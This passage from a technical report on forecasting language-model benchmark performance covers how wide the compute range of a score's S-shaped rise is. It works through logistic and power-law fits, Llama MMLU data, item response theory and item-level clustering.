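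Forecasts also get worse as they extrapolate further, even within a single training run. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used snapshots of OLMo-3-7B from its first 80,000 training steps to predict ten benchmark scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. They compared a logistic in the logarithm of training steps, a curve based on loss, and a curve based on a proxy metric. The proxy is a statistic collected while the model processes a worked solution, such as how often the next token is among the model's top five predictions.

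The average errors were 5.5 points for the logistic, 5.9 for the loss and 2.4 for the proxy. The logistic's error was almost zero on OpenBookQA, a science test, but 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA. Each benchmark's error comes from one final score, so the ranking on any single benchmark is weak evidence, but the proxy beat the logistic on seven of the ten.

Proxies are promising for forecasts, but estimating a transition width from one also requires relating it to compute. Snapshots of one model are a poor substitute for a model family because they all have the same parameter count and the noise in neighboring snapshots is correlated.

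Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic about forecasting in general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, reversed direction, or improved suddenly.

Lourie and colleagues classed 61% of tasks as irregular after checking whether accuracy was close to linear in a transformed validation loss. They did not back-test logistic curves in compute, and they say that a sigmoid better describes the tasks with sudden improvement. The 61% is therefore not a failure rate for the logistic, although Patel and colleagues cite it as showing that most such fits fail to extrapolate.

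They also found that the same task can behave differently in two studies, which is more worrying for anyone measuring a width. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one set of models but improved steadily in another, where the number of answer options and other details differed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

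In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how well fitted curves carry over to other models. For 66 tasks, they fitted a logistic from validation loss to accuracy, then used it to predict models' accuracy from their true loss. The average error was 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 for a neural network trained to extrapolate scores. The logistic and the broken power law had errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. A slope fitted to one family may therefore be inaccurate for another.

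### Why a partial curve leaves the width open

Suppose that a test has 250 items with written answers, so that guessing earns nothing, and that five models between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP score from 7% to 37%. The table shows three curves fitted to these invented scores:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Measured score | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 60% | Simple law, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
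| 10^21 | 7% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| 3.2 × 10^21 | 12% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| 10^22 | 19% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| 3.2 × 10^22 | 27% | 26.8% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 10^23 | 37% | 37.6% | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| 6.7 × 10^23 | none | 58% | 49% | 51% |
| 10^25 | none | 82% | 57% | 68% |
| **Transition width** | | **4.4 OOM** | **3.6 OOM** | **6.3 OOM** |

Every fitted value is within 0.9 points of the measured score, which is less than the scores' standard errors of 1.6 to 3.1 points. The data therefore cannot be used to distinguish between the three curves, even though the largest transition width they give is 75% greater than the smallest.

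The two logistics agree at the bottom because the one with the lower ceiling has a steeper slope (1.23 per OOM instead of 1.00), which compensates for the ceiling over the range of the data. Its midpoint is also lower, at 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3.2 × 10^23. The simple law fits the same points despite being much wider because most of its width is in the upper half, where there are no models.

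A model at 10^24 FLOP would help separate the two logistics, which predict 62% and 51%. The simple law predicts 54%, which is too close to the lower logistic to distinguish with a standard error of about 3 points. Separating those two would take a model closer to 10^25 FLOP.

Adding benchmark items would reduce the sampling error but not the differences between models. Even within Krajewski and colleagues' single recipe, scores typically lay about a point from the simple law's curve, a larger gap than the differences between most of the fitted values in the table.

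A successful back-test does not show which curve is right either. At 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted model, the logistic with the 60% ceiling and the simple law are only 2 points apart, which is about the average error that Krajewski and colleagues achieved over the same distance. Both curves could therefore pass the test, even though their widths are 3.6 and 6.3 OOM.

If the scores stop this low, they may be enough to estimate only a local slope. For reinforcement learning compute, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) replaces the logistic with a straight line where scores have not leveled off, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. In the example, accuracy rises by 18 points between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, whatever the ceiling is.

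### A fitting procedure

A reasonable default is a logistic with the floor and ceiling fixed beforehand, which leaves only the slope and midpoint to fit. If the ceiling is uncertain, the researcher can repeat the fit at each end of its plausible range. Fitting the simple law as well shows how much the width depends on the curve's assumed shape.

Fitting software can settle on a poor solution if its starting values are far from the answer. Good starting values come from rescaling the scores, converting them to log-odds and fitting a straight line to them against the logarithm of compute. Scores at or below the floor have no log-odds, so this step has to skip them, but the final fit should include them. Running the fit from several starting points is a good way to check that it reaches the same answer.

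Sometimes the lowest-compute models follow a different pattern from the rest. Khatri and colleagues got more stable fits after excluding the earliest part of training. A researcher who excludes the lowest-compute models should set the cut-off by compute, not by score, and report the width with and without them.

**Weights.** Each score's weight is one divided by its sampling variance, which is the square of its standard error. On a test with written answers, a score of 5% gets about five times the weight of a score of 50%. The variance should be calculated from the fitted score, not the measured one, because a measured score of zero would get infinite weight.

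Differences between models need a second term:

variance = score × (1 − score) / items + scatter²

On MMLU, sampling error is about 0.4 points, so even 3 points of scatter between models makes the weights almost equal. Leaving out the scatter would make the slope look far more certain than it is.

The researcher can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing a new set of model families at random, with replacement, and repeating the whole fit a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting widths gives a 95% interval. Whole families are drawn because models in a family share their data and recipe, so they tend to fall above or below the curve together. If each of five families covers its own small part of the compute axis, 20 models constrain the slope little more than five would. The same applies to snapshots of a training run. Bhagia and colleagues use roughly 1,400 data points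 for their second step, but these come from only 16 runs.

With five families, the bootstrap can draw only 126 different sets, so the interval will be rough. With three, it can draw only ten, and showing the width after leaving out each family in turn is more informative. The bootstrap should also vary the ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for their forecasts but fixed the ceiling in advance, so their intervals leave out uncertainty in the ceiling.

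The researcher should then back-test the curve by removing the models in the top half or full order of magnitude of compute, refitting, and predicting their scores. A separate test should hold out entire model families. Counting how often the true scores fall within the predicted intervals is also useful. Hu and colleagues did this for their neural network, whose 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the scores. For a transition width, the most relevant check is whether the width changes when the largest models are removed.

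A reported width should come with an interval, which will usually be lopsided because the width is inversely proportional to the slope. In the example, the logistic with a ceiling of 100% has a slope of 1.00 per OOM, with a standard error of 0.11 from sampling alone. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.78 to 1.22, which gives widths from 3.6 to 5.7 OOM around a central estimate of 4.4. If the interval for the slope includes zero, the width has no upper limit.

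The same calculation gives 2.9 to 4.6 OOM for the logistic with a ceiling of 60%, and 5.2 to 8.0 OOM for the simple law. Without independent evidence for one ceiling and one shape, the five scores support any width from about 3 to 8 OOM.

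## How many orders of magnitude benchmarks take

On most whole benchmarks, going from 10% to 90% of the way between chance and the ceiling seems to take 3 to 7 orders of magnitude more training compute, which is a thousandfold to ten-million-fold increase.

The table gives estimates for 14 benchmarks. The Llama scores come from Meta, the PaLM scores from Wei and colleagues, and the full-answer MMLU scores from Gu and colleagues. The "Apple series" is the set of models that Krajewski and colleagues trained at Apple with one recipe. The last column shows how much of the fitted transition lies between the smallest and largest models, and the rest is extrapolated.

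| Benchmark | Models | Training compute (FLOP) | Width (OOM) | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with steps | PaLM | 3.7 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 | 56% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 | 3.0 | 33% |
| MMLU, letters | Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 | 3.4 | 29% |
| GSM8K | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 3.6 | 51% |
| MMLU, letters | three Llama families | 4.2 × 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 | 67% |
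| HellaSwag | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 4.7 | 77% |
| SciQ | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 5.0 | 77% |
| WinoGrande | Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 | 5.0 | 20% |
| GSM8K, answer only | PaLM | 3.7 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.6 | 15% |
| WinoGrande | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 5.9 | 42% |
| WinoGrande | three Llama families, via a capability scale | 4.2 × 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.0 to 9.9 | 17% |
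| TriviaQA | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 6.5 | 38% |
| MMLU, full answers | Pythia and Llama | 1.8 × 10^21 to 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.9 | 51% |
| ARC-Challenge | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 7.2 | 34% |
| ARC-Easy | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 7.3 | 62% |
| LAMBADA | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 7.4 | 62% |
| HumanEval | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 7.6 | 32% |
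| PIQA | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 8.7 | 53% |
| LBPP | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 9.7 | 4% |
| WebQS | Apple series | 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 10.4 | 18% |

In nine of the 20 rows, the models cover at least half of the transition. Their widths range from 2.3 to 8.7 orders of magnitude, with a median of 5.0. The range of 3 to 7 is a judgment that leaves out the extremes. The narrowest estimate comes from only three models, and the widest ones assume a curve that approaches a 100% ceiling very slowly.

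### MMLU in three Llama families

Meta published MMLU scores for three generations of its Llama base models, tested with five examples in the prompt and answers by letter. The last column assumes a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Share of the way up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1.0 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 35.1% | 13% |
| Llama 13B | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9% | 29% |
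| Llama 33B | 1.4 trillion | 2.8 × 10^23 | 57.8% | 44% |
| Llama 65B | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.4% | 51% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3% | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 54.8% | 40% |
| Llama 2 34B | 2.0 trillion | 4.1 × 10^23 | 62.6% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66.7% | 56% |
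| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.3% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 85.2% | 80% |

We get a width by converting the last column to log-odds and fitting a straight line against the base-10 logarithm of compute. For Llama 2 the log-odds are −0.99, −0.42, 0.01 and 0.34. The line has a slope of 1.28 per OOM, so the width is 4.39 / 1.28 = 3.4 OOM.

The same calculation gives 2.8 OOM for the first Llama family and 6.4 for Llama 3.1. This difference may reflect which part of the rise each family covers, rather than wider transitions in newer recipes. The first two families cover mostly the lower half, while all three Llama 3.1 models are in the upper half. If accuracy approaches the ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor, a symmetric curve fitted only to the upper half will overestimate the width.

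The simple law, −ln(accuracy) = A / C^α, has this kind of asymmetry. A ceiling below 100% also matters most for the strongest models. The next table repeats the calculation with both curves and with two ceilings, 100% and the 93.5% that MMLU would have if a faultless model missed every flawed question:

| Models | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 93.5% | Simple law, ceiling 100% | Simple law, ceiling 93.5% |
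|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| All eleven models | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

With the simple law and the lower ceiling, the widths of the three families differ by less than one OOM. Most of the apparent difference therefore depends on assumptions about the top of the curve, and the real difference may be small. Any curve with a slow enough upper half would have a similar effect, so this doesn't show that the simple law is correct.

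Removing a single model can also change the width. Without Llama 7B, the first family's width rises from 2.8 to 4.0 OOM. Llama 7B scored only 10 points above chance, and the letter format may have lowered its score, as it does for other weak models.

The pooled estimate is more reliable. Llama 7B is 13% of the way up the curve and Llama 3.1 405B is 80% of the way up, and they are 3.0 OOM apart in training compute. Any rising curve through both points must be more than 3.0 OOM wide, and this is still true if the ceiling is 93.5%. A range of 3.5 to 4.5 OOM seems reasonable for MMLU with letters.

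Differences between the recipes hardly affect this result. With a ceiling of 100%, giving each family its own midpoint but the same slope changes the logistic width from 4.4 to 4.2 OOM, and the three midpoints are within 0.3 OOM of each other. It is surprising that the midpoints are so close, since Meta improved its training data a lot between the first family and the third. A likely reason is that the smaller Llama 3.1 models were trained for very long, which uses compute less efficiently and offsets some of the gain from better data.

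BIG-Bench Hard gives a similar width, though the evidence is weaker. The four Llama 2 models score 32.6%, 39.4%, 44.1% and 51.2%. If guessing earns about 25% on average, these scores are between 10% and 35% of the way from that floor to 100%, and fitting a logistic gives a width of 3.0 OOM. The simple law gives 4.2, and a logistic for the first Llama family gives 3.9. Raising the floor to 27% lowers the Llama 2 logistic estimate to 2.7. The average also mixes tasks with very different floors, so a proper estimate would rescale each task's scores by its own floor before averaging.

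### Twelve benchmarks with one recipe

Krajewski and colleagues cover the widest range of compute with a single recipe, 4.6 orders of magnitude at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the simple law, the transition width is 1.34 / α, so their fitted exponents should give a width for each of their 12 benchmarks.

The column headings in the table of coefficients appear to be wrong. For ARC-Easy, the table lists A as 0.8320 and α as 8.4951. With those values, −ln(accuracy) would be practically zero even at 10^18 FLOP, so the smallest models would get near-perfect scores.

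The numbers make sense if the first column is exp(−α) and the second is ln A. Then α for ARC-Easy is −ln(0.8320) = 0.184, and the width is 1.34 / 0.184 = 7.3 OOM. Two checks support this reading:

- At 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in the middle of the range of the larger models, the reinterpreted curves give accuracies within 5 percentage points of those implied by the published prediction errors on all 12 benchmarks. For ARC-Easy the two figures are 77% and 78%.
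- In the version of the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens, both quantities grow with the square root of compute if their ratio is fixed, so half of each exponent should be close to α. For ARC-Easy the halves are 0.187 and 0.191. The average of the two halves is within about 0.01 of α on 11 of the 12 benchmarks.

The exception is LBPP, the harder set of programming problems. Its halved exponents are 0.36 and 0.08, compared with an α of 0.14. The largest models solve only about a tenth of the problems, so the fit covers only the bottom of the curve and the estimated width of 9.7 OOM is unreliable. The fit for WebQS, a set of factual questions, has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

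GSM8K has the narrowest transition, at 3.6 orders of magnitude. This may be because a tenth of the training data came from a collection of worked mathematics problems. But PaLM's transition with written-out steps is also narrow, which suggests that the training data isn't the whole explanation.

How much do these widths depend on the simple law? On four benchmarks, the models cover both the 10% mark and the halfway point, so the lower half of the rise is mostly a matter of observation. A symmetric curve through those two points would have the following widths:

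| Benchmark | Lower half of the rise (OOM) | Width if symmetric (OOM) | Width with the simple law (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| WinoGrande | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.8 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

The symmetric widths are 22% smaller, but the order of the benchmarks stays the same, so the difference between GSM8K and ARC-Easy is not an artifact of the curve's upper half.

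The broken power law can give a much lower figure. On TriviaQA it levels off at 51%, and going from 10% to 90% of the way to that limit takes 3.2 OOM, compared with 6.5 for the simple law. But 51% can't be the ceiling, because Llama 2 70B answers about 85% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The broken power law does better on the share-observed measure because the models cover almost all of its narrower transition, but a high share supports an estimate only if the ceiling is credible.

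All of these models are dense, meaning that every parameter processes every token. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fitted HellaSwag scores from a series of mixture-of-experts models, also with 20 tokens per parameter:

accuracy = 0.25 + (ceiling − 0.25) × logistic(c₀ + c₁ × ln(compute))

A curve in which the log-odds follow a power law fit the scores about as well. This suggests that an S-shaped rise is not limited to dense models. In the logistic version, the transition width is 1.91 / c₁.

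### Widths from a common capability scale

A third method measures the width in units of general capability and then converts it to compute. Ho and colleagues fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates. Since many combinations of values would fit equally well, WinoGrande's difficulty is set at 0 and its slope at 1.

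They then relate capability to compute within a model family:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

On this logistic, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 / slope units of capability. Each OOM of compute adds 2.30 × k units, so

transition width = 4.39 / (2.30 × slope × k) = 1.91 / (slope × k)

For WinoGrande, with a slope of 1 and the average k of 0.168, this gives 11.4 OOM. That is implausibly wide, probably because the equation runs from 0% to 100%, while guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande. If the fit used raw accuracies, going from 10% to 90% of the way from chance to a perfect score means going from 55% to 95% accuracy, which takes 2.74 units of capability instead of 4.39.

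The fit suggests that the scores were raw rather than rescaled for chance. In a version of the fit that includes older models, an early GPT-3 model has a capability of 1.01, for which the equation predicts a WinoGrande score of 73%. This is within the 70% to 78% that OpenAI reported for GPT-3, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. If the scores had been rescaled, 73% would correspond to a raw accuracy of 87%.

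The table shows the width of WinoGrande on both readings, for each estimate of k:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Width from raw scores (OOM) | Width from rescaled scores (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| All models with known or estimated compute | 0.22 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

Ho and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis because of distillation. They also warn that progress in recipes over time biases the last row. The k in that row is 31% higher than the average from the three Llama families, which makes the width 24% smaller. This difference directly measures how much a pooled fit can narrow a transition when it ignores that progress.

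The Epoch Capabilities Index, a later version of the same scale, provides slopes for other benchmarks. This version does adjust scores for random guessing, and it places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists slopes of 0.08 per point for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles. The 10–90 widths are therefore 55 points for WeirdML and 21 for ARC-AGI, which is slightly more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

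Converting points to compute requires matching the point scale to the capability scale of the original fit. In that fit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points. With the average k, one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute adds about 9 points, and the range of k from 0.12 to 0.20 gives 7 to 11 points. WeirdML would have a width of 6.0 OOM (range 5.0 to 8.3), and ARC-AGI would have a width of 2.3 OOM (range 1.9 to 3.2).

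These two figures are rough and partly hypothetical. The slopes and the values of k come from different fits, and k describes pretraining in Llama models. Much of the progress on ARC-AGI came from training models to reason, which raises scores without adding pretraining compute. Nobody has shown that scaling pretraining alone would take a model through the benchmark's transition.

### Why the methods disagree

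All three methods apply to WinoGrande, so their results can be compared directly. The Apple series gives a width of 5.9 OOM, and the capability scale gives 6.0 to 9.9. Meta's scores rise from 69.2% to 80.2% across the Llama 2 family, which gives a width of 5.0. They rise only from 70.1% to 77.0% across the first Llama family, which gives a width of 9.0.

Sampling error explains part of this disagreement. WinoGrande's usual test set has 1,267 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, or 2.4% of the distance from chance to 100%. This error alone gives 95% intervals of roughly 4 to 7 OOM for Llama 2 and 6 to 16 OOM for the first Llama family, which overlap slightly. The estimate from the Apple series is inside the Llama 2 interval and just below the other. MMLU has 11 times as many questions, so sampling error explains much less of the variation there.

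Separately, the capability scale tends to make transitions too wide because it gives each model a single number, which ignores specialization. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while several Claude models scored below their predictions on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs. Such differences flatten a benchmark's fitted slope, just as differences in compute efficiency flatten a pooled curve. Multiplying that flattened slope by a k from within one family gives a width larger than the family's own.

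Differences in testing add more scatter. Many of the scores come from external sources that used different prompts, and when a model has several scores on a benchmark, the fit uses the highest. The current index also uses the highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain here. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864). Unlike a logistic, the straight line goes from floor to ceiling over a finite distance, and its 10–90 width is exactly 80% of that distance.

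The methods also cover different ranges of compute. The Apple series stops at 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the training compute of the smallest Llama model, so it shows the early part of the rise on difficult benchmarks and most of the rise on easy ones. The Llama families show the middle and upper part of the rise on MMLU. Comparing widths between benchmarks is most reliable within one series, where the recipe, the curve and the range of compute are the same. In the Apple series, the transition on ARC-Easy is twice as wide as the one on GSM8K with either curve, and this ratio is more reliable than either width alone.

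## Why a benchmark rises more slowly than its questions

A benchmark's accuracy curve is the average of its items' accuracy curves. If different items start to rise at different amounts of compute, the average climbs slowly, even when each item goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved over a short range. Krajewski and colleagues point out that a benchmark's trend therefore depends heavily on which items it contains, which is why they looked for a formula that fits the data instead of deriving one.

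### Averaging items that rise quickly

An item's curve shows the probability that a model answers the item correctly at each level of training compute. A tester can estimate this probability by asking the same model the same question many times.

Suppose that guessing scores zero and that each item's accuracy follows a logistic curve, rising from 10% to 90% over 1 OOM of compute. Suppose also that the items' midpoints are normally distributed around 10^23 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. An item with its midpoint at 10^23 FLOP goes from 10% to 90% between 3.2 × 10^22 and 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But about a sixth of the items have midpoints below 10^22 FLOP, and another sixth above 10^24. The average accuracy is 18% at 10^22 FLOP and 82% at 10^24, so the benchmark takes more than 2 OOM to go from 10% to 90%.

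The variances add, as they do for scatter between models:

benchmark width = √(item width² + (2.42 × spread)²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the midpoints in OOM. The example gives √(1 + 2.42²) = 2.6 OOM. If the midpoints are normally distributed, the exact width is closer to 2.8 OOM.

If the items switched instantly from unsolved to solved, the formula would still give 2.4 OOM. The items' own width therefore adds only 0.2 OOM. The table shows other combinations:

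| Item width | Benchmark width, spread of 0.5 OOM | Benchmark width, spread of 1 OOM | Benchmark width, spread of 2 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 OOM | 1.2 OOM | 2.4 OOM | 4.8 OOM |
| 1 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 2.6 OOM | 4.9 OOM |
| 2 OOM | 2.3 OOM | 3.1 OOM | 5.2 OOM |
| 3 OOM | 3.2 OOM | 3.9 OOM | 5.7 OOM |

The formula assumes that the distribution of midpoints has a single peak. If half of the items have a midpoint of 10^21 FLOP and the other half 10^24 FLOP, the score climbs to about 50%, stays there for roughly 1.5 OOM and then climbs again, so a single logistic would fit the benchmark badly.

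### Working backwards from the benchmark

A benchmark's width puts an upper limit on both the typical item width and the spread of item midpoints, but doesn't determine either. MMLU with letters has a width of about 4 OOM. Its items could all switch instantly, with midpoints spread by 1.65 OOM. They could also each have a width of 3 OOM, with a spread of 1.1 OOM, or each have a width of 4 OOM, with identical midpoints. The total score would look nearly the same in all three cases.

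If a benchmark's transition is 0.5 OOM wide, the typical item's transition can't be wider than that, and the items' midpoints can't be spread by more than about 0.2 OOM. A sharp rise in the total is therefore good evidence that the items rise sharply, but a gradual rise is very weak evidence that they rise gradually.

### Item response theory

To separate the two sources of width, we need results for individual items. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, is the standard way to analyze them. A common version is

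probability correct = guess + (1 − guess) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Each test-taker has one ability, and each item has a difficulty and a discrimination. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker's chance of answering correctly is halfway between the guessing rate and 100%. Its discrimination is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. If ability increases linearly with the logarithm of training compute, an item's difficulty determines the midpoint of its transition in compute, and its discrimination determines the width.

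Researchers have used the method to shorten language model tests and to find faulty items. Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues showed in 2024 that 100 well-chosen MMLU questions are enough to estimate a model's score on all 14,000 well. Land and Bikel searched for wrong answer keys using items with negative discrimination, which stronger models get wrong more often.

Ho and colleagues apply nearly the same equation to whole benchmarks and interpret a benchmark's slope as a measure of how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If every item switched instantly from unsolved to solved, a model would solve exactly the items whose difficulty is below its capability, so the benchmark's curve would be the cumulative distribution of item difficulties. If that curve is logistic, the standard deviation of the difficulties is 1.81 / slope. For the slopes in Epoch AI's capabilities index, this gives about 9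 points for the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI and 23 points for the more varied tasks in WeirdML.

These are upper limits, because items whose accuracy rises gradually and models with different specialties also flatten the curve. The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about as well as the logistic, and would imply that the difficulties are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum.

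Fitting averages therefore doesn't distinguish a benchmark whose items are equally hard and all rise slowly from one whose items range from easy to hard and all rise quickly. It also makes the results depend on how people group items into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would practically double its weight in their fit, even though no answers would change. They accepted these drawbacks because only total scores are available for many benchmarks, and using totals let them include far more benchmarks than earlier work with item response theory.

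### Subjects and difficulty buckets

MMLU groups its questions into 57 subjects, a level between single questions and the total score. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3, it scored 43.9% overall, but its subject scores ranged from 26% on college chemistry to 69% on US foreign policy. Sampling error explains only part of this 43-point gap. With 100 questions per subject, it would put a little over 20 points between the best and worst of 57 equally hard subjects.

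Suppose both subjects follow parallel curves with a width of 4 OOM. Their midpoints would then be about 2 OOM of compute apart, even if GPT-3's true chemistry score were 35%, two standard errors above the measured score.

Subjects don't all improve when the total does. DeepMind reported in 2022 that Chinchilla beat the older Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU with about the same training compute. Chinchilla did better on 51 subjects, equally well on two and worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Some of the four declines may be noise, since the difference between two scores on 100 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. The two models also used different training recipes, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about the effect of more compute.

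OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for smaller groups of items. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest and divided the rest into six buckets according to how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using

−average of ln(pass rate) = A / C^k

where C is training compute, and A and k are constants. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The prediction for the third-easiest bucket was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest bucket. One possible reason is that sorting by the smaller models' results puts some problems in that bucket on which those models did unusually well.

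The report also notes that performance on a single HumanEval problem may occasionally get worse with scale. Average performance can therefore be much more regular than performance on individual problems.

But this forecast is weak evidence about sudden jumps. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. That rule excludes any problem that small models never solve and a larger model solves reliably.

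### Clustering items by how they scale

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, grouped items by their pass rates across model sizes. At ByteDance, they trained nine models on the same data mixture, with training compute ranging from 4 × 10^19 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They gave each item to the smaller models 100 times, and repeated this on neighboring snapshots of each model to average out noise from recent training data. The resulting list of pass rates is an item's difficulty profile. They then used a clustering algorithm to group items with similar profiles, with at least ten items in each group.

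To each cluster they fitted

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a / C^b − c)

This is the simple law with a floor of g and an extra constant, c, that lowers the ceiling. They called a cluster predictable if its fitted a, b and c met certain limits. Three benchmarks had very different shares of predictable items:

| Benchmark | Items in predictable clusters | Items in other clusters | Items in no cluster |
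|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| MATH | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 94% | 1% | 4% |

On MATH, many of the hard questions with scores near zero are outside the predictable group. On BIG-Bench Hard, predictable questions make up a similar share at every level of difficulty, and scores on some of the others go up and down with little overall improvement.

The criteria for calling a cluster "predictable" are loose. A cluster's transition width is 1.34 / b, so requiring b to exceed 0.1 allows widths of up to 13 OOM. The limit on c allows a cluster to level off as little as 37% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The clusters are good evidence that items within one benchmark differ in where they rise, how steeply, and where they level off, but they don't show that a typical item rises sharply.

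Clustering also improves forecasts, though by less than the headline result suggests. Xu and colleagues predicted the largest model's scores on eight benchmarks from models with at most a twenty-seventh of its compute. The average error was 1.55 points, compared with 3.10 for a single curve per benchmark. But the 1.55-point result also used the scores of Qwen2-72B, another developer's model of similar size, to convert predictions for the predictable items into predictions for the full benchmark. Without that model the error was 2.65 points, so clustering alone reduced the error by only 0.45 points.

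The same paper gives a mathematical reason to avoid mixing easy and hard items. If a model's loss on an answer is L, its probability of producing that answer is exp(−L). Theory predicts the average loss, but a benchmark reports the average probability. For two items with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the average pass rate is 50%, while the average loss corresponds to a pass rate of only 30%. For small differences between items,

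average of exp(−L) ≈ exp(−average L) × (1 + variance of L / 2)

The correction disappears when all the items have the same loss, which is why a formula for loss should work better within a cluster. (Xu and colleagues write the correction as the variance of the loss divided by twice its mean. Their proof supports that expression for the pass rates, not for the loss.)

### Skills learned in order of frequency

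One theory of why items have such different midpoints is that models acquire separate skills one at a time, starting with the ones that help most often in predicting text. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls these skills quanta. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or a rule for continuing a number sequence, and a model either has it or doesn't.

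They assume that the k-th most useful skill applies to a share of text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a constant. If a model has learned the first n skills, the loss that remains comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their shares gives

loss = minimum loss + constant × n^−α

This is a smooth power law, like the one researchers observe for language models, although every individual skill arrives in a single step.

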